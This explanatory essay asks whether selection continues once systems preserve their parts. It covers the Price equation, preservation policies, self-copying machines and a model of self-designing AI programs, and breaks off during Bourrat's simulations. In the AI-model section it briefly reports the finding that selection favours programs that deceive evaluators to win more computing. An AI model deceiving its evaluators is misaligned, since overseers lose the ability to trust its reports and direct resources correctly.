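# Does cultural and technological selection persist once designed systems preserve their parts?

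## What does it mean to say that technology would end Darwinian selection?

In Darwinian selection, a population changes because some members last longer or leave more copies of themselves than others. Charles Darwin described this in plants and animals. Later writers saw the same pattern in ideas, customs, companies and machines, and from the 1860s onward some of them argued that human technology would end it. Biological selection depends on the badly adapted dying without offspring and on errors in reproduction producing new variations. Engineers can repair things that would otherwise fail, and they can copy without error. A civilisation that did both thoroughly might keep its people, customs and machines as it wanted them for as long as it wanted. Opponents of this view argue that some things would still spread faster than others, and that selection needs little more than that.

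### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwinian selection to three conditions: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Variation means that the members of a population differ, and heredity means that their copies or descendants resemble them. Fitness is how much a member contributes to the next round of the population by surviving, being copied or growing.

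The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) use moths as an example from biology in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. Some moths are darker than others, and offspring resemble their parents. On sooty trees, predators catch fewer of the dark moths, so dark moths become common. When smokeless zones let the trees lighten, the population can turn pale again. Eating with chopsticks fits the same pattern. People differ in how they eat, a newcomer can learn the habit from a teacher, by imitation or from a film, and the habit spreads where chopstick users pass it on more often than fork users pass on theirs. Among machines, cars also fit the pattern. Models differ, each car is built from a blueprint, and manufacturers build more of the models that sell. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin describe such blueprints as genomes in *Artificial Life* (1990).

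The three conditions are not specific to biology, a point several theorists have emphasized. As *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) recounts, Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that scientific discovery and individual creativity, like biological evolution, work by blind variation followed by selective retention. In 1983, Richard Dawkins proposed, under the name "universal Darwinism", that Darwinian selection will emerge wherever its conditions hold.

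The most general definition of selection comes from the population geneticist George Price, whose manuscript of about 1971 appeared after his death as *The Nature of Selection* (1995). It treats selection as a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some kinds of thing last longer or spread more than others. Price imagines a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths. Someone pours a little from each flask into its own beaker, taking more from the strong solutions than from the weak. This counts as selection because the average strength is now higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. It would not count if the amounts poured were unrelated to the strengths. The example involves no death, offspring or rivalry. Price also found an equation that measures the change.

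A designer works out a form to serve a purpose before anyone builds the thing, whereas selection has no purpose and consists only of some things lasting and spreading more than others. But both can act on the same object, and a person's choice can even cause the selection. Price deliberately left minds out of his definition of selection, so a change counts whether a natural force or someone's preference produced it. Hodgson and Knudsen likewise point out that Darwin illustrated natural selection with the choices of animal and plant breeders, and that a bankruptcy follows from many people's deliberate decisions though no one person planned it.

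So designers can supply all the variation in a population while differences in spread still determine the population's makeup. Authors write on purpose, for example, but they don't decide which books will be in print in a century. Computer viruses were already an example in 1990, when Farmer and Belin observed that they fell into well-defined family trees even though human programmers had made most of the changes. Random changes nearly always broke the program.

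*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the variants a designer judges best can differ from those that succeed. Each lineage has an inherited tendency to take one of two actions. In each generation the environment rewards one action, and individuals who took the other leave no offspring. In one version, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When this learning works well enough, the population adapts faster than one that relies on natural selection alone. But if individuals evaluate their variants against the wrong target, they converge on the wrong behaviour, and more search makes them do so sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because lineages that do better in the actual environment outgrow the others, though the correction may be slow. The model is idealised,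 with two actions and two states of the world, but it shows that evaluating variants in advance does not replace later selection by results.

### The claim that selection would end, and the reply

The claim that technology would end Darwinian selection is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, told the Anthropological Society of London on 1 March 1864 that the human mind had freed the human body from natural selection. In *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man*, he added that humans were also taking some of the power of selection from nature and would one day live on an earth that produced only cultivated plants and domestic animals. In *Consilience*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson (1999) wrote that humanity "is about to decommission natural selection" and would soon have to decide what it wished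 to become.

Wallace and Wilson expected only *natural* selection to end, the part that happens without anyone choosing. A farmer who sows one strain of wheat and abandons another also changes the make-up of the world's wheat, which is selection by Price's definition and in Darwin's own usage.

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *The Darwinian Interlude* (2005), an essay in MIT Technology Review, that Darwinian selection had already ended. He built on the microbiologist Carl Woese's account of early life, in which cells of all kinds shared genes, so a useful chemical process that arose in one could spread to the rest. Then one cell, more efficient than its neighbours, stopped sharing, and its offspring became the first species. Species competed for some three billion years, until, in Dyson's account, that era ended about 10,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* began to dominate and reorganise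 the biosphere. He held that change since then has come mainly from culture, about a thousand times faster, and that "cultural evolution is not Darwinian", because cultures spread more by sharing ideas than by genetic inheritance. Genetic engineering now moves genes between species too, and Dyson expected it to do away with separate species.

The argument depends on a narrow meaning of "Darwinian". Dyson, following Woese, used it to mean intense competition for survival among species that do not interbreed. Culture is not Darwinian in that sense. But Dyson also described a time before the first species, when cells shared genes and the whole community advanced because the genes of the most efficient cells spread through it. Some genes spread more than others, which changed the make-up of the population. The same happens with ideas that pass from one culture to another. Sideways transmission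 changes the route of inheritance but does not remove the differences in spread. Dyson's later position was more guarded. Dyson (2019), in *Biological and Cultural Evolution*, still held that culture would dominate the future, but added that biological evolution "has not stopped and will not stop", and accepted Dawkins's "memes" (units of culture that spread as genes do) as a powerful influence that does not explain everything.

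Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, took the contrary view. He said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution is "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. The remark is remembered largely because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, quoted it to dispute it in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007).

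Farmer and Belin had reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. In 1990 they forecast that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would design the first of them, and the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Their evolution would be partly Lamarckian, meaning that parents could pass on characteristics they acquired during life. For example, a giraffe might realise that a longer neck would be nice for its offspring and use genetic engineering to provide one. Culture, they argued, already works like this. People invent on purpose and pass on what they have learned, and more successful ideas still replace the others. On this view, design speeds evolution up. The forecast rests on an analogy and does not prove that designed organisms *must* remain subject to selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for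 self-designing AIs* (2026) still starts from a similar expectation, that the traits of future AI systems will depend both on engineering and on how successfully earlier systems propagate their descendants.

### Three ways to preserve the parts

In a designed system, the makers decide what the parts are and how to copy, repair or replace them. Seed banks and chains of identical restaurants are examples. Whether such a system escapes selection depends a good deal on how its makers preserve the parts, and "preserve" can refer to at least three policies. For example, the founders of a library might want to preserve its collection forever.

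The librarians might insist on **exact copying**. The library's press makes every new copy from a checked master, and if a misprint slips into one copy, nobody prints from that copy. Errors are therefore never inherited, and no new version of a book can arise by accident. But the policy doesn't fix how many copies of each title exist. Librarians could still print ten thousand copies of one title and pulp the last copy of another, and selection among the original titles could continue until only one was left.

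Or they might offer **guaranteed survival**, meaning that the library never loses a book, although it may print more of some than of others. Say it opens with 100 copies of a cookbook and 100 copies of an atlas. Over the next decade readers ask mostly for the cookbook, and the library prints 300 more copies of it and 100 more of the atlas. Every original copy is still on the shelf and there are twice as many atlases, but they now make up a third of the collection instead of half. This is selection in Price's sense, since his model allows a beaker to end up with more than its flask held.

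Under the remaining policy, **fixed shares**, each title keeps the same fraction of the shelves, so the press prints an atlas for every cookbook. Copies can wear out and the collection can grow or shrink, but the proportion of each title stays the same. Selection is a change in these proportions, so there is none among the titles. This is by far the most demanding policy, because someone has to keep printing atlases that nobody borrows. It also fixes shares only for the kinds that the librarians count. If the press makes errors, two versions of the atlas can appear, and one can displace the other within the atlas's half of the shelves.

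A library can adopt any of these policies without the others. People who say that advanced technology will "preserve" things rarely specify which they mean.

### Winnowing and cumulative selection

The word "selection" is just as loose. Price counts taking one book from a bookcase as selection, and treats the books left behind as having contributed nothing to the next round. In this sense any winnowing counts as selection, and it is hard to see how a world with differences in it could be wholly free of it.

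Yudkowsky has in mind a much stronger process, cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many rounds of inheritance so that each round builds on the last. Intricate parts require this kind of selection. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible tonight, so the stars in the sky have in a way been selected for long life. But stars don't pass their long lives on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find stars with intricate internal parts for burning longer. Yudkowsky argues that companies are closer to stars than to moths in this respect. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, but a spin-off resembles its parent too loosely for the effects to accumulate over generations. A company's complicated features come from people who thought of them, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a little to the explanation. He also argues that engineers could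 build self-copying machines that would hardly evolve at all.

Hodgson and Knudsen make a related distinction between "subset selection" and "generative selection." Subset selection removes members from a population, as when a wolverine kills the slower reindeer or a shakeout closes the weaker firms. Each round uses up variation, and without a fresh supply the process stops. Generative selection works through imperfect copying, which creates new variation, so it can in principle continue indefinitely.

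Distinguishing winnowing from cumulative selection resolves much of the disagreement. Metzger's conditions (scarcity, competition, and characteristics that can be passed on) are enough for winnowing, but Yudkowsky is right that they don't guarantee cumulative selection. Winnowing can still be important. Hodgson and Knudsen note that subset selection can alter a population of firms within days. Similarly, a library that has come to consist almost entirely of cookbooks has changed drastically, even if no new book has evolved.

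The predictions also assume different preservation policies. Yudkowsky's argument about machines depends on exact copying. Dyson held that Darwinian evolution requires species to go extinct so that new ones can replace them. Guaranteed survival would stop that replacement, but the surviving species could still multiply at different rates. Metzger's sentence applies only where there is competition, so a system with fixed shares, if anyone could maintain one, would not contradict it.

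Exact copying can both hinder and help selection. It prevents accidental variation, so a library with perfect presses and no new authors would have nothing left to select once one title had displaced the rest. But cumulative selection also depends on faithful inheritance over many generations, and exact copying is more faithful than DNA replication. If authors keep submitting new books, including revisions of successful ones, perfect presses copy every improvement without loss, and each round can build on the last more reliably than in nature.

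## How much selection is left when copies are exact and nothing is lost?

George Price's equation, from around 1970, splits any change in a population into two parts. The first is selection, which occurs when some kinds of thing contribute more than others to the next round. The second comes from things changing while they last or when they are copied. Exact copying, guaranteed survival and fixed shares affect different parts, so the equation shows how much selection each policy leaves.

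### The Price equation

Take the library that opened with 100 copies of a cookbook and 100 of an atlas, and held 400 and 200 a decade later. Suppose the cookbook has 300 pages and the atlas 120, and the librarians want to know how the average length of a book has changed. (Any other measurable characteristic would do.) They need three numbers for each kind of book:

- q, the kind's share of the collection at the start, which is one half for each
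- w, its fitness, meaning the number of later books that come from each original book: 4 for the cookbook and 2 for the atlas
- z, the value of the characteristic, here 300 and 120 pages

Capital letters stand for averages over the whole starting collection, so W is 3 and Z is 210. A prime marks a value from the later collection. The share of the later collection that comes from a given kind is q′ = qw/W, and the average length of those books is z′. The biologist Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that q′ refers to descent, not resemblance. A copy of the cookbook that is missing half its pages still counts towards the cookbook's q′, and the missing pages lower its z′.

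The change in the average is the later average minus the earlier one, where Σ means adding up over all the kinds:

ΔZ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Subtracting Σ q′z and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets the right-hand side rearrange into

ΔZ = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The selection term is the sum containing q′ − q, which depends on how the shares change. Changes in the things themselves enter through the sum containing z′ − z, the transmission term. In the library, the cookbook's share rose from a half to two thirds and the atlas's fell from a half to one third, so the selection term is 300/6 − 120/6, or 30 pages. If the press copies perfectly, the transmission term is zero and the average book length rises from 210 pages to 240. If copying errors reduce the average length of the later cookbooks to 294 pages, the transmission term is −4 pages and the overall average is 236.

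Most papers write the same equation in statistical notation:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wΔz)/W

Here Δz is z′ − z, and E is an average over the starting population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much fitness and the characteristic vary together. It is positive when longer books leave more copies and zero when length makes no difference.

The equation can't be false, because it only rewrites a subtraction, and some critics consider this a flaw. Nowak and Highfield called it a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank had used the word "tautology" himself, and replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a second, more revealing way. He grants that the equation alone covers only one round. Predicting many rounds requires added assumptions about how fitness behaves.

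### What each policy removes

When copying is exact, z′ equals z, so the transmission term is zero. This holds for any characteristic that the copying reproduces, such as a text or a design, but not for every measurable characteristic. Frank points out that the transmission term includes every change other than selection, even those caused by lightning strikes. The yellowing of a perfectly printed book would therefore count as well.

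When the shares are fixed, q′ equals q, so the selection term is zero for every characteristic. Selection can still happen within a kind, as between two versions of the atlas, but it then counts towards the transmission term. Frank shows that it can be separated out by applying the equation again within the kind, treating its members as a population. To stop all selection, the librarians would also have to make exact copies or count every variant as a separate kind.

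Guaranteeing that every book survives removes neither the selection term nor the transmission term. If a surviving book counts towards the later collection, the guarantee only requires that fitness, w, never fall below 1, so books can still differ in fitness, with values of 4 and 2, for example. A library that copies exactly and loses nothing therefore has no transmission term, but its selection term is undiminished.

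### The opportunity for selection

How large the selection term can get depends on how unequal the fitnesses are. In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed a measure of this, now called the opportunity for selection. It is the variance of relative fitness:

I = Var(w)/W²

If all kinds have the same fitness, I is zero and selection can't change anything. Otherwise, *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains that I limits the change in mean fitness and in every other characteristic. In one round, selection can't move the average of any characteristic by more than √I standard deviations. For the library, I is 1/9 and the standard deviation of length is 90 pages, so selection can change the average length by at most 30 pages. It changes it by the full 30, because fitness and length are perfectly correlated when there are only two kinds.

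For human populations, Crow divided the index into a part due to early death and a part due to differences in the number of children:

I = D/S + (1/S)(V/x²)

D is the proportion who die before reproductive age, S is the proportion who survive, x is the average number of births per woman, and V is the variance in that number. If survival is guaranteed, D is 0 and S is 1, so the death term disappears and V/x² remains.

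Das and Mithun (2010), in *Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India*, calculated the index from interviews with 196 women in seven villages. Among the Deori, 18% of children died before reproductive age and the index was 0.445, about half of it due to those deaths. With no early deaths and the same pattern of births, it would have been 0.179. In the Assamese Muslim village, only 7% died early, and removing those deaths would lower the index from 0.232 to 0.146. The samples are small (72 and 16 women), but they illustrate how much opportunity for selection can remain when every child survives to reproductive age.

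The broadcaster David Attenborough once said that humans stopped natural selection when they became able to rear 90 to 95% of their babies. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, answer that selection works on relative fitness, and that people who all survive can still differ in how many children they have. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, measure this difference in Polish populations with V/x², the variance in number of children divided by the square of the mean. Their values range from 0.10 among schoolteachers in the town of Koło in 1978 to 0.42 in rural Nur in 1963. These are upper limits on selection. Actual selection is weaker because genes account for only part of the variance in fertility, about 15% by one estimate they cite.

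Some managers of captive animals deliberately lower I, a step towards fixed shares. One steelhead trout hatchery sorted its fish into three size groups and gave each a different growth target, so that the fish would be more alike on release. *Grading by size to reduce the opportunity for domestication selection* estimates that this lowered the opportunity for selection by 21% among individuals and 36% among families. Complete equality is harder to achieve. *Does recognized genetic management in supportive breeding prevent genetic changes* studied a captive breeding programme that balanced the contributions of different families. It found that selection on the number of eggs weakened over the years, but found no sign that selection on the males' ejaculate size or courtship display had relaxed.

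Unequal survival can also result from luck. Sucher, AuBuchon‐Elder and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring maternal line selection driven by differential survival in ex situ collections*, followed 243 saplings of a rare oak, grown from 42 mother trees, in a botanical garden's nursery. After ten and a half months, 129 were alive. Some mothers' lines had survived whole and others had died out, but survival varied no more between lines than it would have if deaths were random. The covariance in Price's equation includes differences in survival whether they come from luck or hardiness, although only a hardy line can be expected to do well again in the next round.

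### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a characteristic, so it can take the place of z in the equation. If copying is exact and each kind's fitness stays constant, the transmission term drops out, and the covariance of fitness with itself is simply its variance:

ΔW = Var(w)/W

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall, and it rises as long as the kinds differ in fitness. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called a version of this the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) quotes his statement that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Dividing both sides by W gives the proportional increase, which *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* notes is equal to I. If readers' tastes stay the same, the library's mean fitness rises from 3 in one decade to 3⅓ in the next, because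 more of its books are cookbooks.

Without mutation, the rise continues until only the fittest of the original kinds has any appreciable share. Copying errors can prevent that. Kenneth Harris of University College London illustrates this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* with a model in which designs are points on a landscape and fitness is the height of the ground. Each copying error moves a copy a short way in a random direction, so copies made at the top of a narrow peak soon drift off it. On a two-dimensional landscape, if the typical error is as large as the width of the peak, the population there grows at only 38% of the summit's fitness. If the error is a tenth of the width, it grows at 90%. A population on a broad hill can therefore outgrow one on a narrow peak twice as high. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which is known as survival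 of the flattest. When copying is exact, copies stay at the top of the narrow peak, and the population there outgrows the one on the broad hill.

Fisher's theorem has limits even when copies are perfect. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a model in which one kind does worse the more common it is. If an established kind always has a fitness of 1.5, and a newcomer has a fitness of 2 minus its own share of the population, the newcomer spreads until it holds half the population and its fitness has also dropped to 1.5. Mean fitness peaks at about 1.56 when the newcomer holds a quarter, then falls back to its starting value of 1.5. Every copy was exact, but the newcomer's fitness fell as it spread. In the Price equation, that loss belongs to the transmission term. *A simple completion of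 Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* accordingly treats the theorem as a statement about only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection.

### Two immortal kinds

Imagine 10,000 self-copying machines, 9,900 of kind A and 100 of kind B. No machine is ever lost and every copy is exact. A's numbers grow by 1% a year and B's by 2%.

| Year | Kind A | Kind B | B's share |
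|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 26,800 | 720 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 119,000 | 14,100 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.43 million | 2.00 million | 58% |
| 565 | 2.74 million | 7.23 million | 73% |

Selection looks weak in any single year. In the first year B's share rises from 1% to 1.0098%, and the opportunity for selection is about one in a million. It peaks at about 24 in a million around year 466, when the two kinds are equally common. But B has the same small advantage every year, and if the whole 500 years are treated as a single round, the opportunity is about 33. A low figure for one round therefore doesn't rule out strong selection over many rounds, provided copying is exact enough for the advantage to persist. If half of B's new copies came out as A, B would grow by only 1% a year and would never gain on A.

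After 500 years, A's numbers have multiplied about 145-fold and every original machine is still running, but A has lost its majority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, extinction and a shrinking share, and only the second applies to A.

If there is room for only 10 million machines, a thousand times the original number, growth stops near year 565 with B at about 73%. Since no machine dies, there is never room for a new one. Each machine then contributes only itself to the next year, so all fitnesses equal 1 and the shares stop changing. The limit stops selection here, even though Perry Metzger listed limited resources among the conditions that guarantee selection pressure. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky makes the general point that scarcity sustains evolution only if a substantial fraction of the population keeps dying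 and freeing resources.

The size of the limit determines how far selection gets before it stops. B would end at about 8% of the population if there were room to grow tenfold, and at about 99% if there were room to grow a millionfold. Guaranteed survival in a finite world therefore ends selection eventually, though perhaps only after one kind makes up nearly the whole population.

Selection resumes when machines break down. Suppose the 10 million places stay full, both kinds keep copying at their old rates, and each year as many machines break down at random as are made. The breakdowns don't favour either kind, but B fills more of the gaps and reaches 99% around year 933. A is then still ten times as numerous as at the start, but it falls below its original 9,900 around year 1170, and by about year 2100 only one or so would be left.

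Under fixed shares, managers would allow one new B for every 99 new As. Both kinds would then grow by 1% a year, and B would stay at 1% of the population. The total population would grow more slowly, reaching 1.45 million in year 500 instead of 3.43 million, and the managers would have to keep blocking half the copies B could make.

All of this assumes that each machine copies itself at a rate that doesn't depend on how many of its kind there are. Growth is then exponential, and *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* explains that when exponential growers share one limited resource, the best of them eventually excludes the rest. Some self-copying molecules grow more slowly because their strands pair up, which interferes with copying. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes such "parabolic" replicators, all kinds of which can coexist. If a kind's total copying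 rate increases only with the square root of its numbers, a kind that copies twice as fast ends up four times as common, so the shares would shift until B settled at 80% and A at 20%.

### When the things being copied design their successors

The machines above never produce a new kind. In April 2026, Harris modeled the opposite case mathematically, using AI programs that write their own successors. In each generation, a program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on its own code. People can't choose what it proposes, but they decide how much computing to allocate to its descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness. There are so many possible programs (the number of different programs that could fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits) that the model treats their number as infinite and assumes that no design ever recurs. The possible designs therefore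 form a tree that branches forward forever.

Mean fitness need not rise in this model. Harris gives the simplest counterexample, a tree without branches, in which each program has exactly one possible successor. If each successor is worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. There is never more than one kind of program at a time, so fitness has no variance and the selection term in Price's equation is zero. All the change comes from the transmission term, which represents design in this model.

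A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program R has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have 2. After one generation P's line is three times as large as R's. After four generations R's line has multiplied eightfold and P's is still at three. Harris's measure of long-run success, the **lineage exponent**, is the average factor by which a program's whole line of descent multiplies per generation, in the limit of many generations. It is 1 for P and 2 for R. If two groups of programs make up the population between them and one has the higher exponent, that group's share approaches 100% and the other's approaches zero, provided the growth rates settle down. (They can also fluctuate forever, and then a group may repeatedly almost take over and fall back.)

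No descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line already includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the size of the step halves each generation. Fitness starts at 1 and can approach but never reach 2. Only the line that takes the better step every time keeps an exponent of 2. A branch that takes a single worse step can dwindle to a negligible share even if it improves in every later generation.

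To find what would make fitness rise reliably, Harris first tries a mild form of preservation, in which every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the population's long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness that any reachable design has or approaches. If η is 10%, the guaranteed growth is a tenth of that highest fitness, and mean fitness can keep oscillating above and below that level.

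Under the stronger condition, η-locking, every program has at least a chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

The proof compares the growth rates of two groups. If the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%, one group could be all locked programs with a fitness above 1.9, and the other all remaining programs. Some reachable design has a fitness of, say, 1.95, and once locked, its copies multiply 1.95-fold in every generation. The other group grows more slowly. Its programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply at most 1.9-fold. Its unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so their contribution to their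 own group grows at most 1.8-fold. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999. A one-in-a-million chance of locking would also be enough, though the takeover might take far longer.

Parts are preserved here only by exact copying, and only in some descendants. No line is guaranteed to keep its share of computing, and the shares change. If people gave every program the same amount of computing, fitness would be constant and no line would gain on another. Locking some descendants as exact copies works because it stops new designs from undoing what selection has already gained, while the unlocked programs keep exploring new designs. The population doesn't have to settle on one design. If new designs keep improving on earlier ones by ever smaller margins, locked copies of the later designs keep displacing locked copies of the earlier ones.

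Without the upper bound on fitness, a new program can be so fit that its descendants vastly outnumber all the locked copies made before it, and most of those descendants can have zero fitness. If this happens repeatedly, programs with zero fitness can make up nearly all of the population outside the fraction η. Mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at some times, but Harris leaves open whether it can keep falling back to low ones.

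The model also leaves out much that real AI systems do. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs are doing. A program's fitness doesn't depend on how common its rivals are, whereas Svensson and Connallon's model shows that mean fitness can fall when it does. Designs can't merge or borrow code from one another, although engineers often reuse code. Fitness means only the computing that people allocate, which may not match what is good for them; Harris shows, for instance, that selection favours deception if deceiving evaluators earns a program more computing. Locking is also a strong assumption, since a locked copy must stay exact forever. Harris also leaves open how much of the result would hold if copies preserved their parents only in part.

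## Can selection act on things that last but do not reproduce?

The self-copying machines and self-designing programs described above all multiply, but much of what people try to preserve, such as cathedrals and dams, does not. A civilisation that had finished building might make few new things for a very long time, yet its buildings and machines would still differ in how well they lasted. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such differences are enough for selection, mostly using rocks, aspen groves and the whole Earth as examples.

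Guaranteed survival has a different effect here than it had in the library. A thing that leaves no copies has a fitness of 1 if it lasts and 0 if it doesn't, so if its keepers never lose anything, there is no selection, as with the immortal machines once they had run out of room. Exact copying makes no difference until somebody builds a replacement. Fixed shares would require the keepers to replace each lost thing with one of the same kind.

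### The case that lasting is enough

Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. As it weathers, the feldspar turns to clay, while the quartz grains hardly change and wash down to the shore, which is why so many beaches are made of quartz. The biologist Leigh Van Valen considered this natural selection in the nonliving world, and the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2013) starts from it in *From survivors to replicators*. If a handful of 100 grains includes 30 of quartz, and weathering leaves 27 of those and 7 of the others, quartz has gone from 30% to 79% of the grains, although there is less of it than before. The Price equation applies to this case without any adjustment.

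The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle applies the same reasoning to Gaia, James Lovelock's hypothesis that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that there is only one Earth and that it has no daughter planets, so it can't have evolved by natural selection. Doolittle was an early critic too, but he has become more sympathetic. If there are many living planets, those with features that help them last will make up a growing share of the survivors, even if planets never compete or reproduce. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle proposes extending Lewontin's conditions so that differences in persistence count alongside differences in reproduction.

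Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, makes persistence a measure of fitness. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, draws on clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems, for which counting offspring works badly. Thousands of apparently separate aspen trees, for example, can be trunks of one plant with a shared root system. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses the resulting puzzles about what counts as reproduction. If a new aspen trunk is only growth, then a new violet at the end of a runner seems to be growth too, even after the runner snaps. The biologist Daniel Janzen went further and regarded all the dandelions grown from one plant's asexual seeds as a single very large tree without a trunk. On that view, a dandelion could fill a meadow without reproducing, but its persistence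 could still be measured.

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make the broadest claim, proposing a law of nature that covers stars, minerals and life. In all three, many components can combine in a vast number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last better than others. They describe three kinds of selection. The first is for static persistence, as when a mineral from deep inside the Earth lasts at the surface because its atoms can't easily rearrange. The second is for dynamic persistence, as when a star or a hurricane lasts while matter and energy flow through it. The third is for the ability to keep producing new functions.

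Minerals are their best non-living example. About 20 kinds condensed from the gas around ageing stars, and mineralogists have catalogued more than 5,900 on Earth. New minerals often form when older ones change, so later stages build on earlier ones without reproduction.

### Why critics think it achieves little

Few critics deny that the proportions change. They object instead that the change produces nothing further. According to Bourrat, the philosopher Samir Okasha calls such change weak selection and finds it uninteresting because it can't produce adaptations.

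Godfrey-Smith treats this as a matter of degree. In a paradigm Darwinian population, such as a culture of bacteria, heredity is reliable, variation is plentiful, and success depends more on the members' own traits than on luck. Marginal populations lack some of these features. Quartz grains have the last one, because their survival depends on their own hardness, but they have no heredity. And if nothing reproduces, some members can do better than others only if the population shrinks. Weathering can therefore explain why most of the surviving grains are quartz, but not how quartz came to exist.

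Both sides of the dispute use stars as an example. Yudkowsky objected in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that stars don't pass their long lives on to other stars. Early stars were mostly hydrogen and helium, and later ones do contain heavier elements that earlier stars made. But many of those elements come from the explosions in which stars end, so a star doesn't contribute more of them by lasting longer. This raw material also doesn't tend to reproduce whatever made some of the earlier stars durable. Wong and colleagues themselves accept that stars don't increase their functional information in the way life does, and that non-living examples of evolution seem bounded.

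### How many bits survival can supply

Functional information gives the dispute a common scale. Suppose that out of all the possible arrangements of some parts, a fraction F does a job at least as well as the one in hand. The functional information is then

I = −log₂ F

measured in bits. If one arrangement in 1,024 is good enough, that is 10 bits. A strand of RNA ten units long has about a million possible sequences, so no function it performs can require more than 20 bits.

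Survival can be measured in the same way. If half of a set of objects perish, and which ones perish depends only on their features, the round supplies one bit of information. If 999 in 1,000 perish, it supplies about 10. Without copying, however, the lost objects are never replaced. A million objects can be halved only about 20 times before one is left, so their survival can supply at most 20 bits in total, however long the losses take. With copying, the survivors refill the population, and the next round starts from a million again.

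| Rounds in which half perish | Objects left without copying | Most bits without copying | Most bits with copying and new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 or none | 20 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits for copies with a single parent, and luck reduces them. The last column also holds only if new variants keep arising. If every copy is exact and nobody adds a design, selection can only choose among the original million, and the total in that column also stops at 20 bits.

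In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), the computer scientist Rudy Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins, using a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. The lock opens on the phrase "methinks it is like a weasel" without its spaces. Picking out that phrase takes about 108 bits. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to open the lock. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock opens within about ten minutes when the letters must come right in order, and in about a minute and a half when they can come right in any order.

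Larger numbers add surprisingly few letters. A billion random tries can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each would find one of about twelve. Arthur puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at roughly a trillion. Eliminating all but one of them would supply about 40 bits, enough to specify between eight and nine letters.

Inheritance also works slowly. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. But a million generations allow about 1,300 such replacements in succession, and each can depend on the ones before it. These successive replacements let biology reach what he estimates as thousands of bits.

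So survival alone will not build anything complex. In a designed system it doesn't have to, because people supply the complexity, as they do in Yudkowsky's companies. Selection can still discard something people wanted to keep, since twenty bits are enough to pick one design out of a million.

### From survivors to replicators

Bourrat agrees that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in a population of pure survivors, though he says enormous numbers or great luck could in principle produce one. More interestingly, he claims that survivors can turn into something more powerful, and he supports this with simulations.

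The first begins with 5,000 individuals that can't reproduce. Each has its own fixed chance, between 0 and 99%, of surviving a round. Those with the highest chances make up a growing share of the population for a while, and then all the individuals die.

Bourrat next adds one individual that can reproduce but whose offspring cannot. Even though he gives this individual the best survival rate and fertility the model allows, the population in the run he reports is extinct after about 700 rounds.

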